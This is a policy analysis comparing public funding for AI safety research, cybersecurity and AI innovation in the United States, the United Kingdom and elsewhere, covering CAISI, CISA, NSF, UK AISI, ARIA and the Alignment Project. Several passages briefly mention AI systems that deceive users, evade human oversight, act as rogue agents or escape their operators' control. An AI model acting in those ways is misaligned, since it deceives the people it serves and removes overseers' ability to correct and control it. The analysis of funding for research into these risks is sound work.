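Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

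The informal arrangement may avoid a fight with Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the FY2026 funding bill would require agencies to get congressional approval before using funds to relocate offices or employees. Asking staff to report to someone else leaves the centre and its budget at NIST, at least formally.

Critics worry that officials could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the president or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make AI policy. Supporters of the arrangement think working more closely with the president's staff could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

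The supporters are right that CAISI has lacked influence. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline. But Transformer reports that the decision depended mostly on a contest between the president's advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. CAISI's results might matter more if its staff regularly spoke to the people who make these decisions.

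But the critics have stronger evidence so far. The White House had already removed one director, and the administration had stopped the centre from publishing. Closer supervision would make similar decisions easier, and outsiders would struggle to notice if officials softened an unpublished report. By contrast, the arrangement had brought no additional appropriation by early December.

A CAISI director who depends on the White House for a larger budget also has a reason to avoid findings that embarrass it, such as evidence that a company it favours has released an unsafe model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring CAISI to publish its main results, but H.R. 9363 would leave publication to the director, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints.

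The president's FY2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the first since the Hugging Face attack and since CAISI began reporting to the White House. If the administration intends to give the centre more money as well as more attention, the request should include more than the $27 million proposed before either event.

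## How is money divided between cybersecurity, AI safety and innovation?

Cybersecurity and AI innovation both receive far more federal money than AI safety research. For FY2026 Congress gave about $2.6 billion to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, and up to $10 million to CAISI, the AI testing centre. For FY2027 the Trump administration wants to cut cybersecurity funding and spend heavily on AI innovation, but money saved on CISA would not normally go to AI programmes, because Congress funds CISA and AI programmes through separate bills. Programmes compete most directly for money inside agencies such as NSF, where AI safety, AI for science and every other subject share one budget.

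### The three areas side by side

The table separates what a president requested, what Congress provided and what agencies committed to pay. Public claims about AI funding often mix these up. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Area and programme | FY2025 appropriated | FY2025 obligated | FY2026 requested | FY2026 appropriated | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
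| Cybersecurity: CISA | about 2,870 | – | about 2,370 | about 2,600 | about 1,900 to 2,200 |
| Cybersecurity: NSF's CyberCorps scholarships | 72 | – | – | – | 22 |
| AI safety: CAISI | 10 | – | no increase | up to 10 | 27 |
| AI safety and standards: all AI work at NIST, including CAISI | 51 | 38 | – | 56 | 73 |
| Innovation: NAIRR academic computing | – | – | – | 30 | – |
| Innovation: AI at the Energy Department | 265 (one-off) | – | – | – | 1,200 |
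| Innovation: AI infrastructure for the armed forces | – | – | – | – | 46,000 |
| All three areas: AI at NSF | 965 | – | 655 | – | 655 |

NSF's FY2025 amounts are what the agency planned to spend on AI out of its appropriation, because Congress doesn't set a total for AI at NSF. The Energy Department's $265 million is a one-off sum, while its $1.2 billion covers AI across the department, so comparing them doesn't show how fast its AI spending is growing. The table has no FY2027 appropriations because none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

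CISA's budget is about 260 times CAISI's, but most of it pays for protecting networks and helping state and local governments. The gap is much smaller for research alone. DARPA reported $261.9 million for cybersecurity research in FY2025, about three times the middle estimate of $81 million for AI safety research at civilian agencies.

### Cuts to cybersecurity

The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget two years in a row. For FY2026 it proposed a cut of roughly $490 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*. Congress cut the budget by $268 million from the FY2025 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, which is a little over half of what the White House proposed.

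The White House proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by about $707 million for FY2027. That would leave CISA with roughly $1.9 billion if the cut is measured from the FY2026 appropriation, or $2.2 billion if it is measured from the FY2025 one. The baseline is uncertain because CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, had no full-year budget when the administration published its request on 3 April 2026. Congress did not pass one until 30 April, according to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*.

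The administration justifies the cut partly by accusing CISA of focusing on censorship, a reference to its past work on election misinformation. Representative Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023. That is about 0.3% of the proposed cut. The administration also calls some state and local cyber programmes duplicative, which, if true, could justify larger savings. But the proposal would close the offices that work with the private companies and local governments that own or run much of the country's critical infrastructure. If CAISI finds that a new model can break into water systems, CISA will need those contacts to help operators prepare.

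The House Appropriations Committee proposed a smaller cut. Its *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) recommends $2.352 billion for CISA, which Democrats called a $250 million reduction, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. The committee would also move $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core work, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*. If that money comes on top of the $2.352 billion, CISA would have about $150 million less to spend than in FY2026.

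The FY2026 figure probably overstates how much CISA could do that year. The Department of Homeland Security was shut down for 122 days of the fiscal year, and Congress passed the department's budget with only five months left.

The administration wants to cut NSF's CyberCorps scholarships, which train students for government cybersecurity jobs, by 70%. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $21.7 million for them, down from $72.1 million in FY2025. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $90 million for FY2027. NSF's computer science directorate, which funds much of the agency's cybersecurity research, would shrink by 63%, from $932.7 million to $346.3 million.

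NIST's cybersecurity work would probably shrink too. The agency reorganised its main research account into seven programmes for FY2027, and cybersecurity seems to fall under digital technology. The House Science Committee gives no separate figure for cybersecurity but reports that almost all of NIST's programmes would lose funding.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the administration's main programme for using AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department is supposed to connect the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one platform, where AI systems can help design and run experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

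The order provided no money, and the mission had no defined budget at first. Congress had already provided some funding in a large tax and spending law passed in July 2025. The law included $150 million to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI and $115 million for the department's National Nuclear Security Administration to speed up its work with AI. In March 2026 the department set up the American Science Cloud, the shared computing system that will run the platform.

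That month the department also offered $293 million for research teams to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that first-stage awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000, and second-stage awards $6 million to $15 million over three years. A single team could therefore receive up to $5 million a year, half of CAISI's appropriation. The table omits the $293 million because the offer is a plan for using the department's money and does not add to its budget.

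Some of this research may help with safety. A team that uses AI to design reactor materials needs to know when its model's predictions are wrong, a problem similar to those studied in the robustness research that NSF funds. But the mission's goal is faster discovery, so researchers will probably work on safety mainly where errors slow the science.

For FY2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, including support for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The department reported $645.7 million in AI research for FY2025, but the two figures may not cover the same activities. The National Nuclear Security Administration would get $32.8 billion for all its work, up 12%.

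Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the Energy Department's $293 million was welcome but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55% cut to NSF. That cut would be $4.8 billion, about 16 times the Energy Department's offer. An NSF representative described the two agencies' work as complementary. Their roles are complementary, since the Energy Department runs large machines and NSF funds thousands of small university teams, but the Energy Department's programme can't replace the grants that NSF would stop making.

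### How much of the $5 billion is new?

In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but none of it is clearly new money. Scientific American reports that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that when Kratsios announced it, he also told Congress that overall federal science funding would fall in 2027. The pledge therefore looks like a decision about how to use agency budgets, which Congress had not passed for FY2027.

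The size of the pledge also suggests that it includes some relabeled existing work or covers several years. Civilian agencies spent about $3.3 billion on all AI research in FY2025, and the administration requested only $4.0 billion for the whole of NSF in FY2027. Finding $5 billion in a single year would be very difficult unless agencies counted a lot of existing spending. The White House included datasets and research facilities in the total, and agencies already pay for many that they could easily describe as part of AI for science.

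The $293 million offer, the $1.2 billion request and the $265 million from the 2025 law may all overlap with the $5 billion, so adding the four amounts would probably count some of the money twice. The $265 million is the only Genesis funding described here that was clearly additional when Congress provided it, four months before the mission existed. The Energy Department may also have used some of its regular FY2026 appropriation for the mission, but that money had to come from within its budget.

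### The $46 billion request for defence AI

The largest AI figure in the FY2027 request is $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for the armed forces. This is about 14 times what civilian agencies spent on AI research in FY2025. It is one of the least certain amounts, because the administration left it out of the regular defence budget.

President Trump requested about $1.45 trillion for defence, according to MeriTalk. Of this, $1.1 trillion would come through the annual appropriations bills. The other $350 billion, including the $46 billion for AI, would come through **reconciliation**, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Republicans used it to add roughly $150 billion in defence funding in the previous budget cycle.

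Appropriators in both chambers disliked the plan, which the House committee called "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's draft defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. MeriTalk's examples of what that money would fund are missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, and it doesn't mention AI infrastructure. The Senate draft also includes $203 billion for all military research, development and testing, but gives no total for AI.

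NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* reports that in mid-November President Trump was still urging Senate leaders to pass the $350 billion. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, after which Republicans cannot pass a reconciliation bill on their own. The $46 billion is therefore unlikely to arrive in full unless Congress acts in the last weeks of 2026.

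Even if it did, little of the money would pay for research into how AI systems fail, because infrastructure means data centres, chips and the power to run them. Safety researchers could benefit if the Defense Department gave them some computing time, but the request, as MeriTalk describes it, does not require this.

### What contract records can show

Contract records confirm that defence dominates federal purchases of AI, but they are a poor guide to research. In an analysis published by Brookings, Denford and colleagues searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion.

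The analysis makes growth look faster than it was. It shows obligations rising 966%, from $675 million in the previous batch of contracts to $7.2 billion in the latest, but the previous batch covers about 20 months and the latest about 30. Per month, obligations grew roughly sevenfold. Some of that growth could reflect officials writing "AI" in contract descriptions more often. Like other keyword searches, this one also misses some AI projects and includes some irrelevant ones.

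Denford and colleagues conclude that the contracts strongly support the AI Action Plan's aim of accelerating innovation. This is hard to accept as evidence of the plan's effect, because the plan came out in July 2025, after about 22 of the 30 months in the latest batch. Agencies must have signed many of the contracts under President Biden.

The biggest problem with using these records to compare safety and innovation funding is that they mostly cover purchases. They include a contract for software that sorts veterans' claims but not an NSF grant to study why language models deceive users. A low share for safety in these records would therefore be weak evidence that safety research receives little funding.

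### AI inside a shrinking NSF

The administration's FY2027 budget request for NSF would protect AI more than other subjects but still cut AI spending by about a third, from the $965.2 million the agency planned for FY2025 to $655.2 million.

| NSF spending | FY2025 plan ($m) | FY2027 request ($m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 965.2 | 655.2 | −32% |
| Quantum information science | 365.5 | 231.2 | −37% |
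| Biotechnology | 413.0 | 248.6 | −40% |
| Advanced materials and manufacturing | 578.9 | 175.9 | −70% |
| Computer science directorate | 932.7 | 346.3 | −63% |
| Whole agency | 8,826.0 | 3,963.2 | −55% |

The rows overlap, as NSF warns in its notes on the first four. For example, a grant for AI that designs new proteins can count as both AI and biotechnology, and may also come from the computer science directorate.

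NSF's budget request would cut AI funding by $310 million but raise AI's share of the agency's budget from 11% to 17%, because funding for everything else would fall by 58%. The administration requested the same amount for AI in FY2026 and called it a slight increase, but NSF now compares it with a much higher figure for earlier spending.

The request may be worse for safety research than the 32% cut suggests. In FY2027, NSF's AI funding would be almost twice the computer science directorate's entire budget, so at least $309 million of it would have to come from other parts of NSF. Those parts mostly use AI to study other subjects, such as materials or living cells. The safety grants that the Federation of American Scientists identified were in the computer science directorate. If NSF's safety research shrinks in proportion to that directorate's budget, it will fall by nearly two thirds.

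NSF could avoid this by protecting safety research within the directorate. Its plans for FY2027 include research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, in line with the AI Action Plan. But it lists these among many other topics, such as computer vision, robotics and new computer hardware, and gives no amount for any of them. NSF is more specific about some innovation work. It wants new AI investments to focus on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum technology, in support of the Genesis Mission, and it plans to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage.

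Under the request, NSF expects to make about 2,100 research grants in FY2027, compared with 5,800 in its FY2025 plan, and to fund 7% of proposals instead of 18%. The number of graduate students it supports would fall from 40,200 to 13,000. Safety research depends on these students as much as other fields do, because many of the people who later work at testing centres and AI companies train on such grants.

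Congress is unlikely to go that far. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF, 20% less than in FY2026, while the Senate committee's draft of November 2026 would provide $8.8 billion, roughly the current level. If the compromise is as close to the Senate's figure as it was for FY2026, NSF would get about $8.6 billion. One year is a weak basis for a forecast, but the incoming Democratic majorities also make a figure near the Senate's more likely.

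The House's FY2027 bill would cut NSF funding for research and science education by 21% from FY2026. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from an association that lobbies for the social sciences, compares the bill's $6.44 billion for research with $7.18 billion in FY2026, a cut of 10%. This cut is smaller because the bill moves science education into the research account, so only the FY2027 figure includes it.

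The House committee also told NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing. If NSF kept AI at $965 million within a $7.0 billion budget, it would have to cut everything else by about 22% from FY2026, only slightly more than the 20% needed if it cut all subjects equally. At the president's requested level, protecting AI in full would leave $3.0 billion for other subjects. The committee also encouraged research on AI's effects on society, but the report language that COSSA quotes does not single out AI safety.

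### Does one area gain at another's expense?

There is little evidence that AI safety funding gains from cuts to cybersecurity. CISA's FY2026 budget was $268 million lower than the year before, while CAISI's appropriation stayed flat. For FY2027, the president proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million and increasing CAISI's by $16 million. The proposed cut is 44 times the increase, so funding AI testing can't explain it.

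The structure of the budget also makes such a trade difficult. Each of the 12 appropriations bills has its own spending limit. The House's FY2027 limits are $64.9 billion for the Homeland Security bill, which funds CISA, and $77.3 billion for the bill that funds NSF and NIST. If appropriators take $250 million from CISA, the money stays in the Homeland Security bill, where they can spend it on Coast Guard aircraft or airport screening. To give it to CAISI, congressional leaders would have to lower the Homeland Security limit and raise the limit for the NSF and NIST bill, which the House Appropriations Committee set $670 million lower than in FY2026.

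Higher defence spending could leave less for CISA, NSF and NIST, so cybersecurity and AI safety are more likely to lose money together than to take it from each other. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that in late November, Republicans and Democrats were still hundreds of billions of dollars apart on the totals for defence and for everything else.

Reconciliation money falls outside the annual spending limits, so NSF would not gain any funding if Congress rejected the $46 billion for defence AI. The administration also requested $900 million for an Antarctic research ship outside NSF's annual budget, while proposing to cut the agency's regular funding by more than half. NSF could not use the ship money for AI grants.

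Agencies make trade-offs within their own budgets. NIST's FY2027 request would cut $47 million from quantum science and biotechnology and add $17 million for AI. The cuts are larger than the increase, so AI alone did not make them necessary, but NIST is still favouring AI over two subjects that share its budget.

At NSF, the Genesis Mission could displace other AI research in the same way. If NSF received the requested $655 million for AI and moved $100 million of it from other AI research to the mission, the rest of its AI research would be 42% below the FY2025 total instead of 32%. Safety projects might lose some of that money, depending on which grants NSF chose to give up. No public record shows that a particular safety project has already lost its funding to the mission.

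Innovation money can also help safety research. A safety team that gets free computing from NAIRR can spend more of its own grant on staff. The benefit depends on how much computing time safety teams get, and most NAIRR users probably work on other subjects.

### How a new label moves the same project

Tests of agent hijacking are both safety and security research, and the same experiments could also count as innovation if a team presents them as a way to help companies adopt AI agents.

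The choice of label can noticeably change the totals. The middle estimate for safety research is $81 million, of which about $53 million is estimated NSF grants on robustness and safety. If NSF began to call all of those grants security research, safety spending would appear to fall by two thirds, to about $28 million, even though no researcher had lost money. The cybersecurity total would rise by about $53 million. NSF's AI total would stay the same, because it already includes robustness and the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

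Researchers have good reasons to change how they label their work. The Trump administration took "safety" out of CAISI's name in 2025, and the House committee has told NSF to favour national security. A team that needs a grant would be sensible to replace "safe" with "secure", as long as the description is still accurate. Agencies have a similar reason to relabel work as AI for science, since the White House wants them to contribute to a $5 billion total.

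A new label can also change which research gets funded over time. Security programmes usually expect a project to involve an adversary, so their reviewers may reject one about a model that pursues the wrong goal without being attacked. If money moves to security programmes from programmes like NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had the opposite rule, research on attacks will probably grow and research on unintended goals shrink, even if the combined budget stays the same.

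If "AI safety" funding falls and "AI security" funding rises by the same amount, researchers may have changed subject or only retitled their proposals. One way to tell would be to recount the grants according to whether each project would still be useful if nobody ever attacked the system. A test of whether an agent deletes files by mistake would still be useful, but a defence against the theft of model weights would not.

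## How do the United Kingdom and other governments fund safety research?

The United Kingdom funds safety research mainly through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has £60 million for 2026/27. That is about $80 million, eight times what Congress gives CAISI and close to the middle estimate for safety research at all US civilian agencies. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the UK government promised the institute another £120 million. Canada, the European Union and India have set aside much smaller sums.

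### UK AISI's money since 2023

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted it to work on safety, but also to build up British capability in large AI models and encourage their use. Under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce soon concentrated on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

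In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Britain therefore funded the work before making its main policy move. The US institute, announced the same week, waited four months for its first appropriation.

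The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, replaced the promise with a definite sum. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains the institute, later published a yearly breakdown (DSIT (2025)). UK financial years run from April to March, and amounts are in millions of pounds.

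| Planned research budget | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA, the agency for high-risk research | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

Under this plan, UK AISI's budget fell by 9% in April 2026 and was then to stay flat, while ARIA's would more than double and UKRI's would grow by 13%. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. The department described the institute's funding as enough "to maintain current operations". Until autumn 2026, the government therefore planned for the institute to stay the same size or shrink slightly while the models it tested became more capable.

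### What the new name changed

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", a change DSIT (2025) called a "reset". Ministers said the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others and concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

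TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treats the new name as narrower, because "safety" also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. But it quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

Kyle was mostly right about AI safety research. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that the institute would test models from any country, whether open or closed, and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the same statement, the minister drew on the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to warn about risks from future systems. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to the goals people intend. The institute would have had little reason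 to fund this research if it had become a cybersecurity agency.

The bias research that ministers dropped belongs to the field of trustworthy AI and mostly falls outside AI safety research. The US renaming four months later had larger consequences because it came with a focus on China, which competed with safety work for CAISI's staff time.

The effect of the renaming on the budget is harder to judge, because the yearly figures begin in 2025/26, after the name changed, and the £100 million of 2023 was initial funding for more than one year. The institute kept a substantial budget under its new name, but the four-year plan did not increase it.

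### The £120 million of October 2026

The UK government first responded to the AI incidents of 2026 with policy. On 12 October it said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to strengthen protection against AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at ways to report near misses. It was also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

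Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI for testing, research and technical standards. The Budget of 28 October confirmed the investment, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

The Treasury's announcement does not specify the period over which the £120 million would be spent. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it were all spent in one year, the budget would rise to £180 million and then fall, and the institute would have to lay people off. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another future spending review, which could change the budget for the later years again.

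The trade association techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security in the package (*Budget Bytes*). Most of this money is not for AI safety research, as the table shows. The table also includes the new unit for rogue agents, which techUK's list leaves out, and the money for British AI companies.

| Budget 2026 measure | Amount (£m) | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 120 | Testing models and research on their risks |
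| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
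| Sovereign AI | 140 | Investing in British AI companies and buying from them |

The biosecurity and cyber measures mostly apply AI to older dangers. They may make the misuse of AI less damaging, but they will not make a model less likely to help an attacker or escape its operators' control. Only the £120 million clearly counts as safety research under the definition used for the United States, and some of that will pay for work on security. The £120 million is still nearly as much as the new money for Sovereign AI, whereas the US budget is far less evenly divided between safety and innovation.

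The biosecurity laboratory will also get up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests. The credits do not go to UK AISI, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

The security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models probably made the funding increase larger or earlier, but it is unclear whether there would have been one without them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase to the incidents. The government would also have had less reason to create a unit for rogue agents without them. The size of the change is further evidence, because a year earlier the government had planned no growth until 2030. But there are other possible explanations. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its submission before the Budget,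 and John Healey had replaced Rachel Reeves, who set the 2025 plan, as Chancellor.

### Six times CAISI's funding, or eight?

In July 2026, Transformer put UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News put CAISI's annual budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Neither states the UK figure it used, but they count CAISI's funding differently. Transformer counts about $15 million, including the federal loan, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation.

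The rest of the difference almost disappears if the two used different British financial years. Hürriyet Daily News converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the possible ratios are:

| UK AISI budget | CAISI at $15 million | CAISI at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26: £66 million, or $89 million | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 2026/27: £60 million, or $81 million | 5.4 | 8.1 |

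Transformer's ratio matches the top left figure, and the Associated Press's matches the bottom right. Both ratios were reasonable when published, because the loan covered July but not November. Eight is the better number for the current year.

Neither ratio includes the new £120 million. If UK AISI gets £100 million a year from April 2027 and CAISI stays at $10 million, the ratio will be about 13. If Congress gives CAISI the $27 million that President Trump requested, the ratio will be about five. The US economy is almost eight times as large as Britain's, so relative to national income, UK AISI's current funding is around 60 times CAISI's.

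Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Even so, its budget per employee is up to twice CAISI's, perhaps because it spends more on computing, salaries and grants to outsiders.

These ratios compare two institutes, and a comparison of all public safety research would be less lopsided. The United States also funds such research through NSF and DARPA. In Britain, UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over four years, an average of £400 million a year, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. There is no published share for safety. If only UK AISI's spending is counted as safety research, safety gets about 13% of UK AISI and UKRI's combined AI funding. The closest US figure, which excludes defence and programmes mainly about other subjects, is roughly 3% to 5%. The British figure excludes AI research in other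 departments, so the true gap is probably smaller, but only a great deal of uncounted research would close it.

### Grants and the Alignment Project

UK AISI tests models with its own staff and also gives grants. In March 2025, less than three weeks after its renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Subjects included preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. According to DSIT, researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, and the institute planned to announce the winners within 12 weeks. It gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible test for public money because companies do much of the research in this field, but applicants have a reason to claim that nobody else would pay.

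The United Kingdom's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund is worth about $36 million, more than three times what NSF announced for projects under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

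To choose projects, UK AISI first published a research agenda that divided alignment into problems for several disciplines, including theoretical computer science, economics and cognitive science. It wanted to attract people who had never worked on AI. For example, a complexity theorist might study how a person with limited time can check the work of a much more capable system. Researchers then applied for grants of up to £1 million, and some could also get free computing time from Amazon. An expert board that includes Bengio and the computer scientist Zico Kolter advises the project.

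Official descriptions differ on how much money the first round used. The Alignment Project says over £27 million is going to more than 60 projects in that round, an average of about £450,000. The government's announcement instead describes £27 million as the total available through the fund, with a second round to open in summer 2026. Depending on which is right, either the second round needed new money or the average first-round grant was smaller.

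The Alignment Project is hard to classify as public or private funding because its listed backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders. Excluding OpenAI's share, at most £21.4 million of the £27 million fund is public money, and the real amount is lower because other private backers also contribute. Counting the full £27 million as British government spending would also count some of it twice, since UK AISI's own contribution presumably comes out of its £60 million or £66 million a year.

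Joint funding allows a small public budget to support more research, and AI companies have a duty to help pay for solving problems their products create. But joint funding also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI is a funder, and Kolter joined its board in 2024. A study that found a flaw in OpenAI's approach to alignment would embarrass the company. The danger is smaller here than in product testing because much of the work is theoretical and researchers can publish it. UK AISI could reduce it further by disclosing how much each funder contributes and keeping companies out of the choice of projects.

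Researchers based abroad can lead British-funded projects, which DARPA's AI Forge does not allow. Britain has few of the world's alignment researchers, so it makes sense to pay the best ones wherever they live. This is harder to defend to voters, who may ask why their taxes support a laboratory in California, but a method for controlling AI systems protects British users whoever discovers it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

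The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is modelled partly on DARPA and gives its programme directors wide freedom over what to fund. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under the mathematician David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The department's four-year plan gives only a total for ARIA, but ARIA programmes usually run for three to five years, so Safeguarded AI probably receives £12 million to £20 million a year.

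The programme set out to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. For example, if an operator wanted AI to balance a power grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about. They would then define what counts as safe, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a certain level. The AI system would propose a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan meets the requirement. A simpler program would check the proof, and if the proof failed, the operator would fall back on conventional controls.

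This method is attractive because nobody needs to trust the AI system or understand how it works; the checker only has to examine the proof. The hard part is getting the model of the grid and the safety requirement right, since even a perfect proof offers little protection if the model is inaccurate. As with DARPA's CLARA, the method suits power grids and similar systems much better than chatbots, for which nobody can write a complete safety requirement.

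Companies under pressure to release their next model were unlikely to fund this approach on the same scale, and so was a testing institute that has to evaluate new models as they come out. If the approach fails, Britain will have lost about as much money as it spends on UK AISI in a year.

### Canada, the European Union and Asia

**Canada** promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in its 2024 budget and opened the institute that November, a year after the Bletchley summit. The funding comes to about US$7 million a year, less than the US CAISI's appropriation. It was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing. The institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research both back the Alignment Project, which gives Canada access to a much larger programme.

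The **European Union**'s AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission needs technical evidence to enforce them. So in 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of work over roughly three years to develop tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is less per year than CAISI gets, but the Commission can use the results to enforce the law, while CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. The EU also funds AI research through Horizon Europe, its main science programme, but doesn't publish a total for safety research. British researchers can compete for that money because the UK contributes to the programme.

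**India** has the clearest split between safety and innovation funding. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Only 0.2% of that, 20.46 crore or about $2.5 million, was for "safe and trusted AI", which covers subjects such as bias as well as safety. The Indian AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, grew out of this part of the mission.

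**Singapore** named an existing centre as its AI safety institute in 2024. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had opened in 2022 with S$50 million for research on privacy and other ways of making technology trustworthy, so it would be wrong to count all of that money as a response to the 2023 Bletchley summit.

**China** publishes no comparable figure for AI safety research. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025 as a counterpart to the Western institutes, brings together existing universities and research centres. Their safety budgets are spread among their other work, much like NSF's grants, so the missing figure does not mean that China spends little.

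### Why the British government could act faster

The UK announced its new funding 95 days after OpenAI's disclosure. President Trump requested a funding increase for CAISI in April, and it was still pending in Congress in early December.

The most obvious difference between Britain and the US is who controls the budget. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect its spending plans to pass, and members of Parliament cannot add money to them. Once the Chancellor had decided on £120 million, the government did not have to bargain with a second chamber and had little chance of losing the vote. The US president has to persuade both the House and the Senate, even when nobody strongly opposes the spending.

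But the American system has also protected research. If President Trump had a British Chancellor's power over spending, he could have given CAISI its $27 million months ago, but he could also have made the cuts he wanted at NSF. NSF probably funds more safety research than CAISI does, so the field might well have ended up worse off.

Multi-year budgets also help with hiring. UK AISI can offer a researcher a three-year post with some confidence, which is harder for CAISI while it depends on stopgap funding. But the four-year settlement can't explain the speed of the October increase, since it had fixed the institute's budget at a flat £60 million and the Chancellor had to go beyond it. The settlement is not a guarantee either, because the department describes its figures as a guide and reserves the right to take money from work that does not deliver.

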